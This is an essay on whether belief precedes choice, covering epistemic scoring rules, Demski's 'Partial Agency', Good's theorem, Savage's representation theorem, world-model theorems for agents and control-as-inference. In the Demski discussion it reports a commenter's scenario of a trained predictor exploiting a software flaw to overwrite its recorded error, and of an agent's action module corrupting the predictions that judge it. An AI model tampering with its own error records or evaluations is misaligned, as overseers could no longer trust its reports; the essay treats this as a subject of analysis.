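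The case is harder if Emily has already taken the bribe. She is certain that there is no child in front of her and that all ten will come out, so by her own credences her expected error is zero. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance. If a person is certain what the chances are, given the evidence, and those chances disagree with their credences, they should use the chances to estimate how inaccurate a belief state is. Emily's evidence includes the sight of the child, which makes the chance that a child is there 1. By that standard, the best state is to believe in all eleven children.

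This is the right verdict on Emily, but it doesn't follow from accuracy alone, because under the principle she should trust her evidence over her credences. Konek and Levinstein defend the principle on grounds of accuracy, arguing that the corrected estimates have higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. But they accept that the principle isn't fully general, since one could construct a case in which a person gains accuracy by having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

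In other cases, fit to the world leaves open what to believe. Two more of Greaves's examples show this:

- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence matches the chance it produces, so whatever credence Bob has, he should prefer it to the alternatives. As an act, adopting a credence x has an expected error of x(1 − x), so the best acts are becoming certain of success and becoming certain of failure.
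- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss will promote her with a chance of 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. Only 0.5 matches the chance it produces. If her credence is 0.8, the chance is 0.2 and she should prefer a credence of 0.2. But if she changed to that, the chance would become 0.8.

Greaves thought Alice clearly must have a credence of 0.5. Konek and Levinstein agree that this is the best act and the only credence that leaves her without a conflict. But they deny that fit straightforwardly supports it, because if Alice had some other credence, she would most prefer a third one, neither her current credence nor 0.5.

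Another response to these cases is to deny that scores should be proper. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that philosophers have conflated two projects under the name of epistemic decision theory, and that propriety can't be true on their own understanding of that theory. Bob's situation suggests why it might fail. If his credence is 0.5, he expects an error of 0.25, but he can work out that making himself certain of success would reduce the error to 0. When we use squared error to evaluate acts like this, someone with a probabilistic credence can expect less error from adopting a different one.

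Konek and Levinstein's distinction seems right, and it keeps accuracy as the source of epistemic value. But it gives belief an odd objective, because a person isn't supposed to pursue it by every available means. A shopkeeper who wanted profit but refused to use half the ways of increasing it would need a further reason for refusing. Emily needs one too, and accuracy doesn't obviously provide it.

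### Optimizing "only in one direction"

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) starts from the same oddity. When beliefs and the world don't match, people change their beliefs, so truth-seeking optimizes "only in one direction". But a formula for accuracy measures the size of the mismatch, which could also be reduced by changing the world. Demski wanted to know how a process could optimize such a formula by changing only the beliefs.

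Demski's answer comes from how engineers train predictors. In supervised learning, a network answers questions one at a time, and training adjusts it according to its error on each. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would make the next question much easier. Training penalizes the worse answer immediately. When the easy question arrives, training strengthens whichever parts of the network answer it well, and these needn't be the parts that made it easy. Parts that only exploit the easy questions benefit without the earlier penalty, so they tend to displace the parts that do the manipulating. Manipulation could still survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs, but he considered that fragile. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits earlier actions for later rewards, so it can encourage a sacrifice now for a gain later.

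A commenter suggested that the explanation was that each question was treated as an independent sample. Demski replied that the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that makes no such assumption. Bayes's rule raises credence in a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the outcome, regardless of how much it influenced that outcome.

In the breakdown forecast, suppose the operator announces the average of two hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by credence. One hypothesis always gives a breakdown a probability of 0.02, and the other gives the true chance, whatever the announcement. If the first starts with a credence of 0.9, the announcement is about 0.03 and the chance of a breakdown is about 0.12. Breakdowns then happen about six times as often as the first hypothesis predicts, so over many weeks Bayes's rule shifts the operator's credence to the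 second. The announcement climbs toward 0.25, where it matches the true chance, but its expected squared error rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

Demski thinks learning ought to work this way, even though the learner gives up some accuracy it could have had. He concludes that a supervised learner "doesn't exactly minimize prediction error". This helps explain his doubts, in the August 2020 thread, about calling epistemics optimization. Updating tends to improve accuracy, but a thorough optimizer of accuracy would make some improvements that updating doesn't.

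The same commenter had a simpler explanation, that people want accurate beliefs only as a means to other goals, and stop pursuing accuracy when it no longer helps. Demski agreed that accuracy is mostly a means, but thought this didn't settle the main question of whether the subgoal is "best understood as optimization, or something else". That seems right, because Emily's denial would still be wrong if she had no other plans for it to interfere with.

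Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that case-by-case training doesn't guarantee that a predictor will leave the world alone. The argument covers sacrifices on one question for the sake of another, but a predictor might manipulate the question in front of it. Training could produce a network that internally searches for ways to lower the number in the computer's memory that records its error. Giving good answers would usually be the best way. But if the network had a good enough world model, it might find an output that exploited a software flaw to overwrite that number, or the stored answer that the software compares with the network's.

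Another commenter agreed that this was possible but would have been very surprised by it. In this commenter's view, networks acquire simple objectives that are easy to define in terms of their inputs, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain instead of a desire to spread their DNA. Wei Dai answered that simple objectives wouldn't score as well on sufficiently varied training data, so more training might eventually replace them. Demski accepted the objection. He concluded that one-directional optimization requires this kind of short-sightedness, which is nearly enough to produce it but not quite.

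The objection also shows that the explanation of honest forecasts is incomplete. When the operator's announcement affects this week's breakdowns, the influence and the error belong to the same case, so separating the cases doesn't prevent the influence from being used to reduce the error. The operator arrives at 0.25 by treating the outcome as fixed when working out how to improve the forecast. Direction of fit reappears here as a rule for calculating an update. So Demski's account explains how a learner can come to follow the rule, but not why it is the right rule for a believer.

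### Evidence and people with no goal of knowing

Emily, the scientist and the forecaster all want to be accurate, but Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) discusses people who don't. It argues against the view that a belief is rational because it serves one of the person's goals, such as believing truths and not falsehoods.

Kelly points out that people often prefer not to know something, such as how a film ends. If somebody blurts out the ending, the listener has a strong reason to believe it, however much they wanted to be surprised. People also don't care at all about some matters, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Someone who comes across good evidence that he was has a reason to believe it, even if they have no interest in the question. Similarly, the alarm is evidence of a fault whether or not the operator who is leaving tomorrow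 has any use for the information.

An instrumentalist could say that everyone has the goal of believing the truth about everything. Kelly finds this implausible, and the film-goer is a counterexample. The instrumentalist could instead propose the weaker goal of avoiding false beliefs. But someone could achieve that by having no opinion about the ending, and a film-goer who still had no opinion after a reliable friend revealed it would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

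Perhaps the benefit comes from the habit of following the evidence rather than from the individual belief. People can't tell in advance which facts they will need, so the habit serves their goals better than deciding case by case. This is a good reason to have the habit, but it may not give the departing operator a reason to respond to this particular alarm, since the operator knows the information will be useless.

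Another reply shifts the goal from the individual to the community. The operator may not need the truth about the machine, but people depend on one another's beliefs, and norms that apply to everyone protect them. Gélineau rejects this idea. He argues that if norms of belief existed for the good of a community, they could allow some members to have false beliefs whenever that was useful to the rest, which is Berker's trade-off on a larger scale. Such norms would also often fail to require belief, since some other attitude might serve the community equally well, and they would give no satisfying answer about what someone alone on a desert island should believe.

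Adam Leite's reply to Kelly (2007) is more promising. Leite separates what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The alarm supports the hypothesis of a fault whatever anyone's goals are, but an instrumentalist can say that whether the operator ought to believe it does depend on goals. This accommodates Kelly's examples, since we can say that the film-goer seems to have a reason because the evidence supports a particular ending. But it also concedes a good deal. If evidential support doesn't depend on goals, then neither does the fact that, given the operator's prior, the alarm supports a credence of 2/3. The goals determine only whether the operator ought to adopt that credence.

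Bondy grants that true beliefs are often worth having, but he rejects the instrumental view as a general account of rational belief, partly because it leads to a regress. One way to put such an argument is that the operator needs a reason to believe that believing in a fault would serve a goal. On the instrumental view, the operator has that reason only if this second belief would also serve a goal, which is a further claim the operator needs a reason to believe, and so on without end. An instrumentalist can stop the regress by requiring only that a belief in fact serves the goal of accuracy, whether or not anyone has reason to think so. But Emily's denial that there is a child in front of her does serve that goal, so it would be rational on this version of the view.

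## Arguments and theorems on whether choice depends on prior belief

### Choosing a method by its results

Choosing the method of forming beliefs that performs best requires predicting how well each method will perform. Those predictions are themselves beliefs, which have to come from some method too. DiGiovanni and Clifton, two researchers in AI safety, make this argument in a forum essay against the idea that a rational method is simply one that "wins". They consider four things that winning might mean and argue that none gives much guidance by itself.

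Winning might mean having worked well in the past. If the operator has relied on gut feeling for years and has usually been right, that is a reason to keep relying on it only if whatever made it reliable is still present. Gut feelings are fairly good for judging people and fairly bad for picking stocks, and psychology gives a rough explanation of why. An operator who moves to a new factory therefore needs a belief about whether its machines fail for the same reasons as the old ones. If the only support for that belief is the good record of the operator's past beliefs, we can ask again whether whatever made those beliefs reliable is still present.

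DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that justification has to end in principles that people accept for some reason other than performance. One candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. Its past success can't justify it, because the hypothesis that it works until a certain date and then stops fits the same record equally well. The obvious objection to that hypothesis is that it is less simple, which assumes Occam's razor.

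Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some methods provably approach the best possible performance, given enough attempts. These proofs assume that people can observe the outcomes they care about and can always try again, but an operator whose mistake burns down the factory cannot try again. Winning might also mean recommending actions that already seem right, but that standard no longer judges a method by its consequences. Finally, winning might mean avoiding plans that are sure to do worse than some alternative. Several theorems about credences, discussed below, are based on this last meaning.

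Bondy develops a related argument of Harvey Siegel's about when it is rational to take a means to an end. Jim wants a pizza and can make only one phone call. According to a sign on the nearest pizzeria, it will be closed for another week. It has in fact reopened early, but Jim doesn't know this, and he has seen that a different pizzeria is open. Calling the nearest one would get him a pizza, but it would be irrational because his evidence indicates that nobody is there. So a means is rational only if the evidence makes it rational to believe that it will work. If beliefs are means to a goal, this requirement leads to the regress described in the last section, in which each belief needs the support of a further belief about whether it serves the goal.

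An instrumentalist could stop the regress by dropping the requirement about evidence, but would then have to call it rational for Jim to phone the pizzeria with the sign. Some philosophers accept endless chains of justification, but Bondy replies that the claims in this chain soon become too complicated for anybody to believe. Others allow beliefs to support one another in a circle, but each step here needs a new claim about the step before, so the chain never returns to an earlier claim. Bondy also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a regress. If rational belief means belief that is a rational means to a goal, and a means is rational only if it is rational to believe that it will work, then the definition is circular.

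These arguments are about justification, so they don't rule out that natural selection or some other optimization process produced the methods people start with. The regress doesn't determine which principles a person should start from. DiGiovanni and Clifton grant that in some sense "anything goes", though they think people can still reflect on which principles are most compelling, as they do in ethics.

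### What evidence adds to a choice

We can calculate what a belief contributes to a single decision. Suppose that running a faulty machine costs 10, running a sound one costs nothing, and stopping either costs 5. If the operator has a credence of 0.4 that the machine is faulty, the expected cost of running it is 4, so running it is better than stopping it.

If the operator can read the alarm first, the best choice depends on the result. After an alarm, the credence in a fault is 2/3 and running would cost 6.67 on average, so the operator should stop the machine, at a cost of 5. After silence, the credence is 0.087, and running costs only 0.87. The alarm sounds with probability 0.54, so the overall expected cost is

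0.54 × 5 + 0.46 × 0.87 = 3.1

The reading is therefore worth 4 − 3.1 = 0.9 to the operator.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes the expected result of the best choice worse, and that it makes it better unless the same option would be best whatever the evidence showed. If the operator intends to run the machine regardless, reading the alarm leaves the expected cost at 4, because the costs after an alarm and after silence average out to 4. The operator can therefore always do as well as before by ignoring the alarm, and can do better by switching to the other option when the alarm or silence makes that option better.

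The theorem has several conditions:

- The evidence must be free. If reading the alarm cost more than 0.9, the operator should run the machine without reading it.
- The operator must expect to update by Bayes's rule and then take the best option. An operator who took alarms as a sign of a sound machine would run it after an alarm and stop it after silence, at an expected cost of 5.9. Not looking would be better.
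- Looking must not change the situation. Good's theorem doesn't apply if the test might damage the machine, or if other workers become careless once they know that somebody is monitoring it.

Evidence can improve accuracy without being useful for a decision. The less reliable alarm from the discussion of scoring rules, which goes off with probability 0.6 if the machine is faulty and 0.4 if it is sound, slightly improves the operator's expected accuracy, but at these costs it does not improve the decision. After an alarm the credence in a fault is exactly 0.5, so running and stopping both have an expected cost of 5, and after silence running is better. The operator therefore does just as well by always running the machine.

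Good's theorem explains why someone who wants to choose well would normally want evidence, but it gives no such reason to someone with no decision to make, like the operator who is leaving tomorrow. It also assumes that the operator already has credences. An operator who started with a credence of 0.1 in a fault would calculate that even the more reliable alarm was worth nothing, because running would still be the better choice after it sounded. So deciding how much evidence to collect is an optimization problem whose inputs already include beliefs.

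### Deriving credences from preferences

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in 1954 started with a person's preferences among options and derived both credences and utilities from them. A utility is a number representing how good an outcome is.

Ramsey's method begins with something the operator doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If the operator wants a prize and is equally happy to receive it on heads or on tails, their credence in heads must be 1/2. Ramsey then uses the coin to measure utilities. If the operator finds an outcome exactly as good as a coin flip between two others, its utility is halfway between theirs. He can then use these utilities to measure other credences. If the operator is indifferent between losing 4 units of utility for certain and losing 10 units only if the machine is faulty, their credence in a fault is 0.4.

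Savage started from axioms about preferences among actions. One of them implies, for example, that if two actions would have the same result whenever the machine is sound, the operator's preference between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility, with exactly one set of credences and one set of utilities (apart from the choice of scale).

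If credences are just part of a description of someone's preferences, it is hard to see how they could come before choice. The same idea appears in arguments based on avoiding bad plans. The operator has four possible plans for responding to the alarm:

| Plan | Expected cost if faulty | Expected cost if sound | Best for a starting credence in a fault of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 10 | 0 | Below 0.25 |
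| Stop only after an alarm | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| Always stop | 5 | 5 | Above 0.875 |
| Stop only after silence | 9.5 | 3.5 | None |

The last plan costs more than the second whether the machine is faulty or sound, so nobody should follow it. Each of the others is best for some range of credences. An operator who merely avoids the dominated plan will therefore act like someone who has credences and minimizes expected cost. The complete class theorem in statistics is a general result of this kind.

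But an operator might stop the machine after alarms only because the manual says to. That operator acts as if their credence were somewhere between 0.25 and 0.875, but may never have thought about the probability of a fault. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, the whole family of arguments shows that a sensible person's behaviour fits some set of credences, but not that the person should consult credences when deciding. The credences that fit may have nothing to do with what the person believes. Someone could even use a range of credences instead of a single number and still avoid sure losses, provided they follow a suitable rule for choosing among plans.

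A further problem is that choices don't determine the credences unless we make an assumption about the utilities. Suppose one operator has heard an alarm and has a credence of 2/3 in a fault. A second operator has a credence of only 1/3, but cares twice as much about what happens if the machine is faulty and half as much about what happens if it is sound:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
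| Credence in a fault | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility of running a faulty machine | −10 | −20 |
| Utility of stopping a faulty machine | −5 | −10 |
| Utility of running a sound machine | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of stopping a sound machine | −5 | −2.5 |
| Expected utility of running | −6.67 | −6.67 |
| Expected utility of stopping | −5 | −5 |

Each of the second operator's credences is half or twice the first's, and the utilities it multiplies differ by the inverse factor, so the expected utilities are the same. This holds for any option, including bets, because the value of winning a bet could also depend on the machine's condition. Observing their choices after they learn more wouldn't distinguish them either. A second alarm would raise the first operator's credence to 6/7 and the second's to 3/5, but they would still rank every option in the same order.

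Savage's theorem picks out the first operator's credences by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every circumstance, so that stopping the machine is a loss of 5 whether or not it is faulty. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. Stopping a faulty machine might be worse, for example, because the operator then has to break the bad news to its owner. Counting "stopping the machine and truthfully reporting a fault" as a separate outcome creates another problem. Savage's method needs preferences about every outcome in every circumstance, so the operator would need a preference about truthfully reporting a fault in a machine that has none.

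The first operator might say that a fault is likely, and the second that it is unlikely. If the machine turns out to be faulty, the first operator's squared error is 0.11 and the second's is 0.44. Anyone who thinks credences only summarize choices has to deny that the two operators really disagree, which is hard to accept when one is so much more accurate.

### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals

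Other theorems assume that an agent succeeds and derive what information about the world its behaviour must contain. An early example is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem establishes only that some optimal controller's actions are a fixed function of the system's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this function can be trivial. It could assign the same action to every state, so a person who stopped a machine every morning regardless of its condition would count as a model of it.

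Richens and Everitt prove the stronger result that an agent who reliably does the right thing after changes to its environment must have information about what causes what. Suppose the operator knows how often faults and alarms occur together, but not whether faults cause alarms or alarms cause faults, perhaps by shaking something loose. When the alarm goes off by itself, this makes no difference, because the credence in a fault should be 2/3 either way. But if somebody sets off the alarm by hand, the credence should stay at 0.4 if faults cause alarms and rise to 2/3 if alarms cause faults. At the costs above, the operator should run the machine in the first case and stop it in the second.

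The general theorem covers an agent that is told how its environment has changed and makes good decisions after any of a large set of such changes. For almost all such decision problems, an observer could work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone, or an exact one if the decisions are optimal. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who treats them well without trial and error, must know roughly how that treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

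The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must affect how well things turn out without first changing the environment. The second assumption holds for predictions and diagnoses but not for most actions. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove it, and that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of a causal model.

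Richens and colleagues consider agents that act on their environment and can pursue many different goals. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. The robot's choice of which to try first is evidence of which it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices reveal actual probabilities.

Suppose pressing a reset button clears a jam with probability 0.7. Researchers let an agent choose between two goals for the next 100 jams, that the button works at most r times or that it works more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If r is 20, the agent should choose "more than 20", and if r is 90, it should choose "at most 90". An optimal agent switches when r reaches about 70, so the researchers can infer a probability of about 0.7 even if the agent never states or explicitly calculates one.

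For agents that aren't optimal, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With p at 0.7 and goals of 1,000 steps, the error is at most 0.022 for an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, and at most 0.065 for an agent that succeeds only 10% as often. For a rare event with p at 0.001, the bound for the 90% agent is 0.0015. This is larger than p, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened.

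The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can fully observe every state and can always get back to it. It also assumes that the agent is competent at a family of goals. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, but could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

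This result avoids the ambiguity between credences and utilities because the researchers give the agent its goals and need only recover its world model, whereas Savage had to recover beliefs and values together. Richens and colleagues also object that Savage's theorem doesn't connect the recovered beliefs to the real world. One might be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

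The theorem depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step, its choices don't limit what the probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. So an agent can optimize perfectly for such immediate goals without an accurate world model.

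Two later papers test how far the theorem extends. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version for agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Apart from its first move, it can pursue these goals perfectly well by acting at random, as long as it doesn't matter how long it takes. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false.

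*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent lacks the required competence across a set of goals, its behaviour can count as competent under a different model of the environment, so the behaviour doesn't identify each probability. The paper argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only around certain critical steps, such as bottlenecks that many plans pass through. If so, an observer should expect to recover an accurate model of only those parts of the environment.

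Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that belief comes before choice. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would contain the same information without containing any belief that the agent consulted before acting. An agent could also acquire its model and its skill together, through the same training. The theorem does make it much harder to argue that an agent could pursue many long-term goals well without any information about how the world works.

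### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution favours useful perceptions over true ones. In their "fitness beats truth" theorem, one imaginary organism identifies the most probable state of the world and takes the best option for that state. Its rival takes the option with the highest expected payoff. On average, the rival never does worse and usually does better.

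The first organism makes the same mistake as the operator in the first section, who ran the machine because it was probably sound and ignored the 0.4 credence that it had an expensive fault. The second organism uses the probabilities of both states in its calculation, so it is in effect a Bayesian with credences. The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but only weak evidence against forming accurate credences.

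Hoffman has another argument that doesn't depend on this comparison. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of salt, and its senses can sort food into only two categories. The categories "about right" and "too little or too much" would be more useful to it than "a little salt" and "a lot". The animal's goal would therefore determine what it represents. Its senses would track payoffs instead of quantities, so it couldn't tell a food with no salt from one with far too much.

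Berke and colleagues reply that animals have more than one goal. A person may want to know how well a stick would burn or whether it would make a good weapon, but the stick looks the same for either purpose. If perception stays the same while goals vary, it has to provide information useful for all of them. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceptions that track payoffs and those that track the world disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

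This fits well with the theorems about agents. An animal with one fixed need can get by with a representation of what satisfies it, much as an agent with only immediate goals can get by without accurate probabilities. A more general picture of the world is worth having because goals vary. On this account, accurate perception evolved because it helped animals choose well, even though each later choice depends on what the animal perceives.

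### A protected layer for learning

If choices depend on beliefs, an agent that could adjust its own beliefs might meet its goal by changing them instead of the world. Suppose the operator's goal is a low expected cost. Lowering the credence in a fault from 0.4 to 0 reduces the expected cost of running the machine from 4 to 0 without changing the machine. Demski argued in 2019 that learning agents therefore seem to need a predictive part that the rest of the agent can't freely manipulate.

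His argument builds on the point that learners get direct feedback on their predictions but not on the actions they didn't take. If a factory's profits rise after fifty decisions, someone has to work out which ones helped, which normally takes a model of how the factory works. So the agent first learns to predict and then uses its predictions to judge its actions. If the part that chooses actions could alter the predictions used to judge it, it could make its choices look good, and the agent would stop learning.

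Demski found this arrangement unsatisfying. An agent with limited computing power should concentrate on predicting what matters, so practical concerns should influence how it forms beliefs, and a strict barrier would prevent that. He also worried that an agent with full control over itself would remove the barrier, and with it the structure that let it function as an agent. He didn't claim to be highly confident in any of this.

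One commenter saw no conflict in an agent having a predictive part with its own standard. The commenter wanted accurate beliefs and compared the belief-forming part to a pocket calculator, which is useful to its owner without sharing their goals. On this view, brains let goals influence beliefs somewhat but make it hard for goals to corrupt them outright. Demski largely agreed, and added that the predictive part would be safer if it had access to the rest of the agent's plans. A good enough predictor could then account for attempts to mislead it, as long as nobody tampered with its hardware or inputs.

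Another commenter questioned whether the predictive part was necessary. In a method called REINFORCE, a program makes its recent actions more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one, without predicting anything. Demski first replied that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into separate episodes, like games of chess, so that each reward clearly belongs to one set of actions. The commenter suggested giving less weight to older actions instead. Such a program would sometimes penalize an action and sometimes reward it for results it didn't cause, but Demski came to think these mistakes should average out. He accepted the method as a plausible counterexample, though perhaps only for an agent that keeps returning to similar situations.

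Evolution is a clearer exception, as Demski had noted, because it improves creatures' behaviour using only their reproductive success. But an individual animal can't learn that way during its life, since the method works by letting some animals die. These exceptions suggest that separate predictions are not necessary for learning to act, but that they make learning much faster in a complicated world.

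Other objections concerned the barrier itself. One commenter noted that in theories of predictive processing, the same machinery handles both perception and movement, so there may be only one learning process. Demski thought this was relevant but suspected that it obscured the problem more than it solved it. Another commenter described a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of the environment. In that theory, the rule for updating beliefs depends on the agent's utilities. For example, an operator might know how often a faulty machine sets off the alarm but have no credence about how often a working one does. If the operator responds by preparing for the worst case, which case is worst depends on the costs of running and stopping the machine, so those costs affect how the operator interprets the alarm as well as what the operator does afterwards.

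## Formal models that treat decisions as inference

The theory at the end of the last section lets utilities influence how an agent updates its beliefs. Some formal models go further and treat choosing as a form of believing. In these models, an agent supposes that things have turned out well, uses Bayes's rule to infer which action it probably took, and then takes that action. If this works, choice, which is the clearest case of optimization, might need no separate mechanism and would be a special case of belief formation.

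### Inferring an action from its success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard derivation of this idea, which researchers call control as inference. Suppose the operator has two buttons, one with a utility of 1 and the other with a utility of 0, and out of habit presses each equally often. The derivation adds an imaginary event called success, whose probability depends on the utility of the action:

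probability of success = exp(utility ÷ temperature)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the temperature is a positive number that the modeller chooses. Since a probability can't be more than 1, no utility can be above zero. Subtracting 1 from both utilities meets this condition without changing the difference between them. At a temperature of 1, the probability of success is then exp(0) = 1 after the better button and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 after the worse one.

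Now suppose that success has occurred, and ask which button the operator pressed:

- Better button: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Worse button: 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18

Dividing by the total gives 73% for the better button and 27% for the worse one. The operator picks a button at random with those probabilities. In general, the probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times exp(utility ÷ temperature). This is the same arithmetic as the update on the alarm, with utility in place of evidence.

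At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of choosing the better button is over 99.99%. Even if habit favoured the worse button nine to one, it would be 99.96%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the best action approaches 1, so maximization is the limiting case of a proportional response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same limit for decisions made over many steps. It also notes that economists can use the model in reverse, to infer people's rewards from their behaviour.

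But the 73% is itself the solution to an optimization problem. Levine shows that this way of choosing maximizes expected utility plus the temperature times the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice is:

| Probability of the better button | Expected utility | Entropy | Total at temperature 1 | Total at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
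| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is Zellner's minimization with utility in place of fit to the evidence. So the derivation shows that deciding and updating can have the same mathematical form, but not that either is more basic.

### What the success event stands for

Nobody observes success in these models. The operator hears the alarm and could check its 0.9 by testing a hundred faulty machines, but no similar test could check the 0.37, because it only restates how much worse one button is than the other.

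Levine acknowledges that one can delete the success event, multiply each action's prior probability by exp(utility) directly, and get exactly the same results. He keeps the event because it makes the derivation clearer. The utility is therefore an input to the model, used where a likelihood would normally be. An operator with beliefs but no utilities couldn't do the calculation.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows with a simple example that the vocabulary can also mislead. In a version with ten actions, one action pays 1 and eight pay 0.9. The last, the mystery action, pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. It therefore has a 50% chance of being the best action, and the eight have no chance. But control as inference, applied to the average payoffs at a temperature of 1, gives the mystery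 action a probability of 4% and each of the eight about 10%. With a hundred actions, the mystery action's probability falls to 0.4%.

An agent that can choose many times should try the mystery action early, because it loses 3 once if the action turns out badly but gains 1 on every later round if it turns out well. An older method, Thompson sampling, picks each action with probability equal to the agent's actual credence that the action is best, so it tries the mystery action half the time.

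O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the original problem of learning and choice was already an inference problem, because the agent has to infer how its actions will affect what it later learns and the rewards it gets. Solving that problem exactly takes too much computation in all but the simplest cases. They object that the usual shortcut produces numbers that look like credences about which action is best but aren't. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism.

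### Inference that becomes wishful thinking

Supposing that things went well can also distort beliefs about the world. In the last section's example, stopping the machine costs 5, while running it costs 10 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. An operator with a credence of 2/3 in a fault should therefore stop it.

At a temperature of 1, the probability of success after running the machine is 2/3 × exp(−10) + 1/3 × exp(0), or about 0.33. After stopping, it is exp(−5), or about 0.007. With equal priors on the two actions, conditioning on success gives running the machine a probability of 98%. This is because success after running the machine is strong evidence that it is sound, which lowers the operator's credence in a fault from 2/3 to less than 0.0001. Lowering the temperature makes the mistake worse, because in the limit the operator picks whichever action has the best possible outcome,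 however unlikely that outcome is.

Levine describes the problem as the agent behaving as if it had some control over its luck. He solves it by fixing the probabilities of each action's outcomes, so that assuming success changes only the probabilities of the actions. The operator then compares expected costs and stops the machine with 84% probability, which approaches 100% as the temperature falls.

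So this form of control as inference gives the right action only after the modeller has prevented it from revising beliefs about the world. This is fairly direct evidence that belief has to come before choice, as an input to it, even in a model designed to merge the two. The correction resembles the barrier Demski proposed around an agent's predictions, and it matches the advice in *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* to keep preferences out of predictions.

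### Active inference

Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, merges belief and choice more thoroughly. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* explains that, under this theory, the brain can reduce a single quantity, called free energy, in two ways. It can change its beliefs to fit its sensations, or act so that its sensations fit its expectations. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the room is cold or put on a coat.

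For a single observation, free energy is the quantity minimized in Zellner's derivation. After an alarm, Bayes's rule reduces it to 0.616. Changing beliefs can't reduce it further, because 0.616 is −ln 0.54, which measures how surprising the alarm was. To lower it further, the operator would have to bring about a less surprising observation.

This leads to a bad choice if the operator uses ordinary beliefs. Silence has a probability of 0.46, so it is slightly more surprising than an alarm, and the operator would have a reason to set the alarm off. Active inference avoids this by building preferences into the expectations. If the operator expects silence with a probability of 0.99, an alarm has a surprise of 4.6 and silence 0.01. The operator then has a strong reason to get the machine repaired.

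Cutting the alarm's wire would also bring silence. The theory partly discourages this by scoring plans higher when the agent expects to learn from them. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) identifies this bonus as the expected relative entropy of the agent's beliefs after an observation relative to its beliefs before it. The bonus is 0.19 for the working alarm and zero for a disconnected one. Whether that is enough to keep the operator from cutting the wire depends on how strongly the operator expects silence.

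Millidge and colleagues also explain that control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the goal from outside, as the probability of success, whereas active inference puts the goal into the model. The model then tends to predict that the agent will get what it prefers. The two theories are mathematically close, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from control theory. But they differ on whether an agent needs unbiased beliefs. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2019) reports that inaccurate models can support adaptive behaviour, partly because of their inaccuracy. That is plausible for an agent with narrow needs, like the animal that only has to know whether food contains the right amount of salt.

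### The dark room

If minds try to avoid surprise, we might expect people to shut themselves in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. They don't, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes that perception and action must serve purposes beyond reducing surprise.

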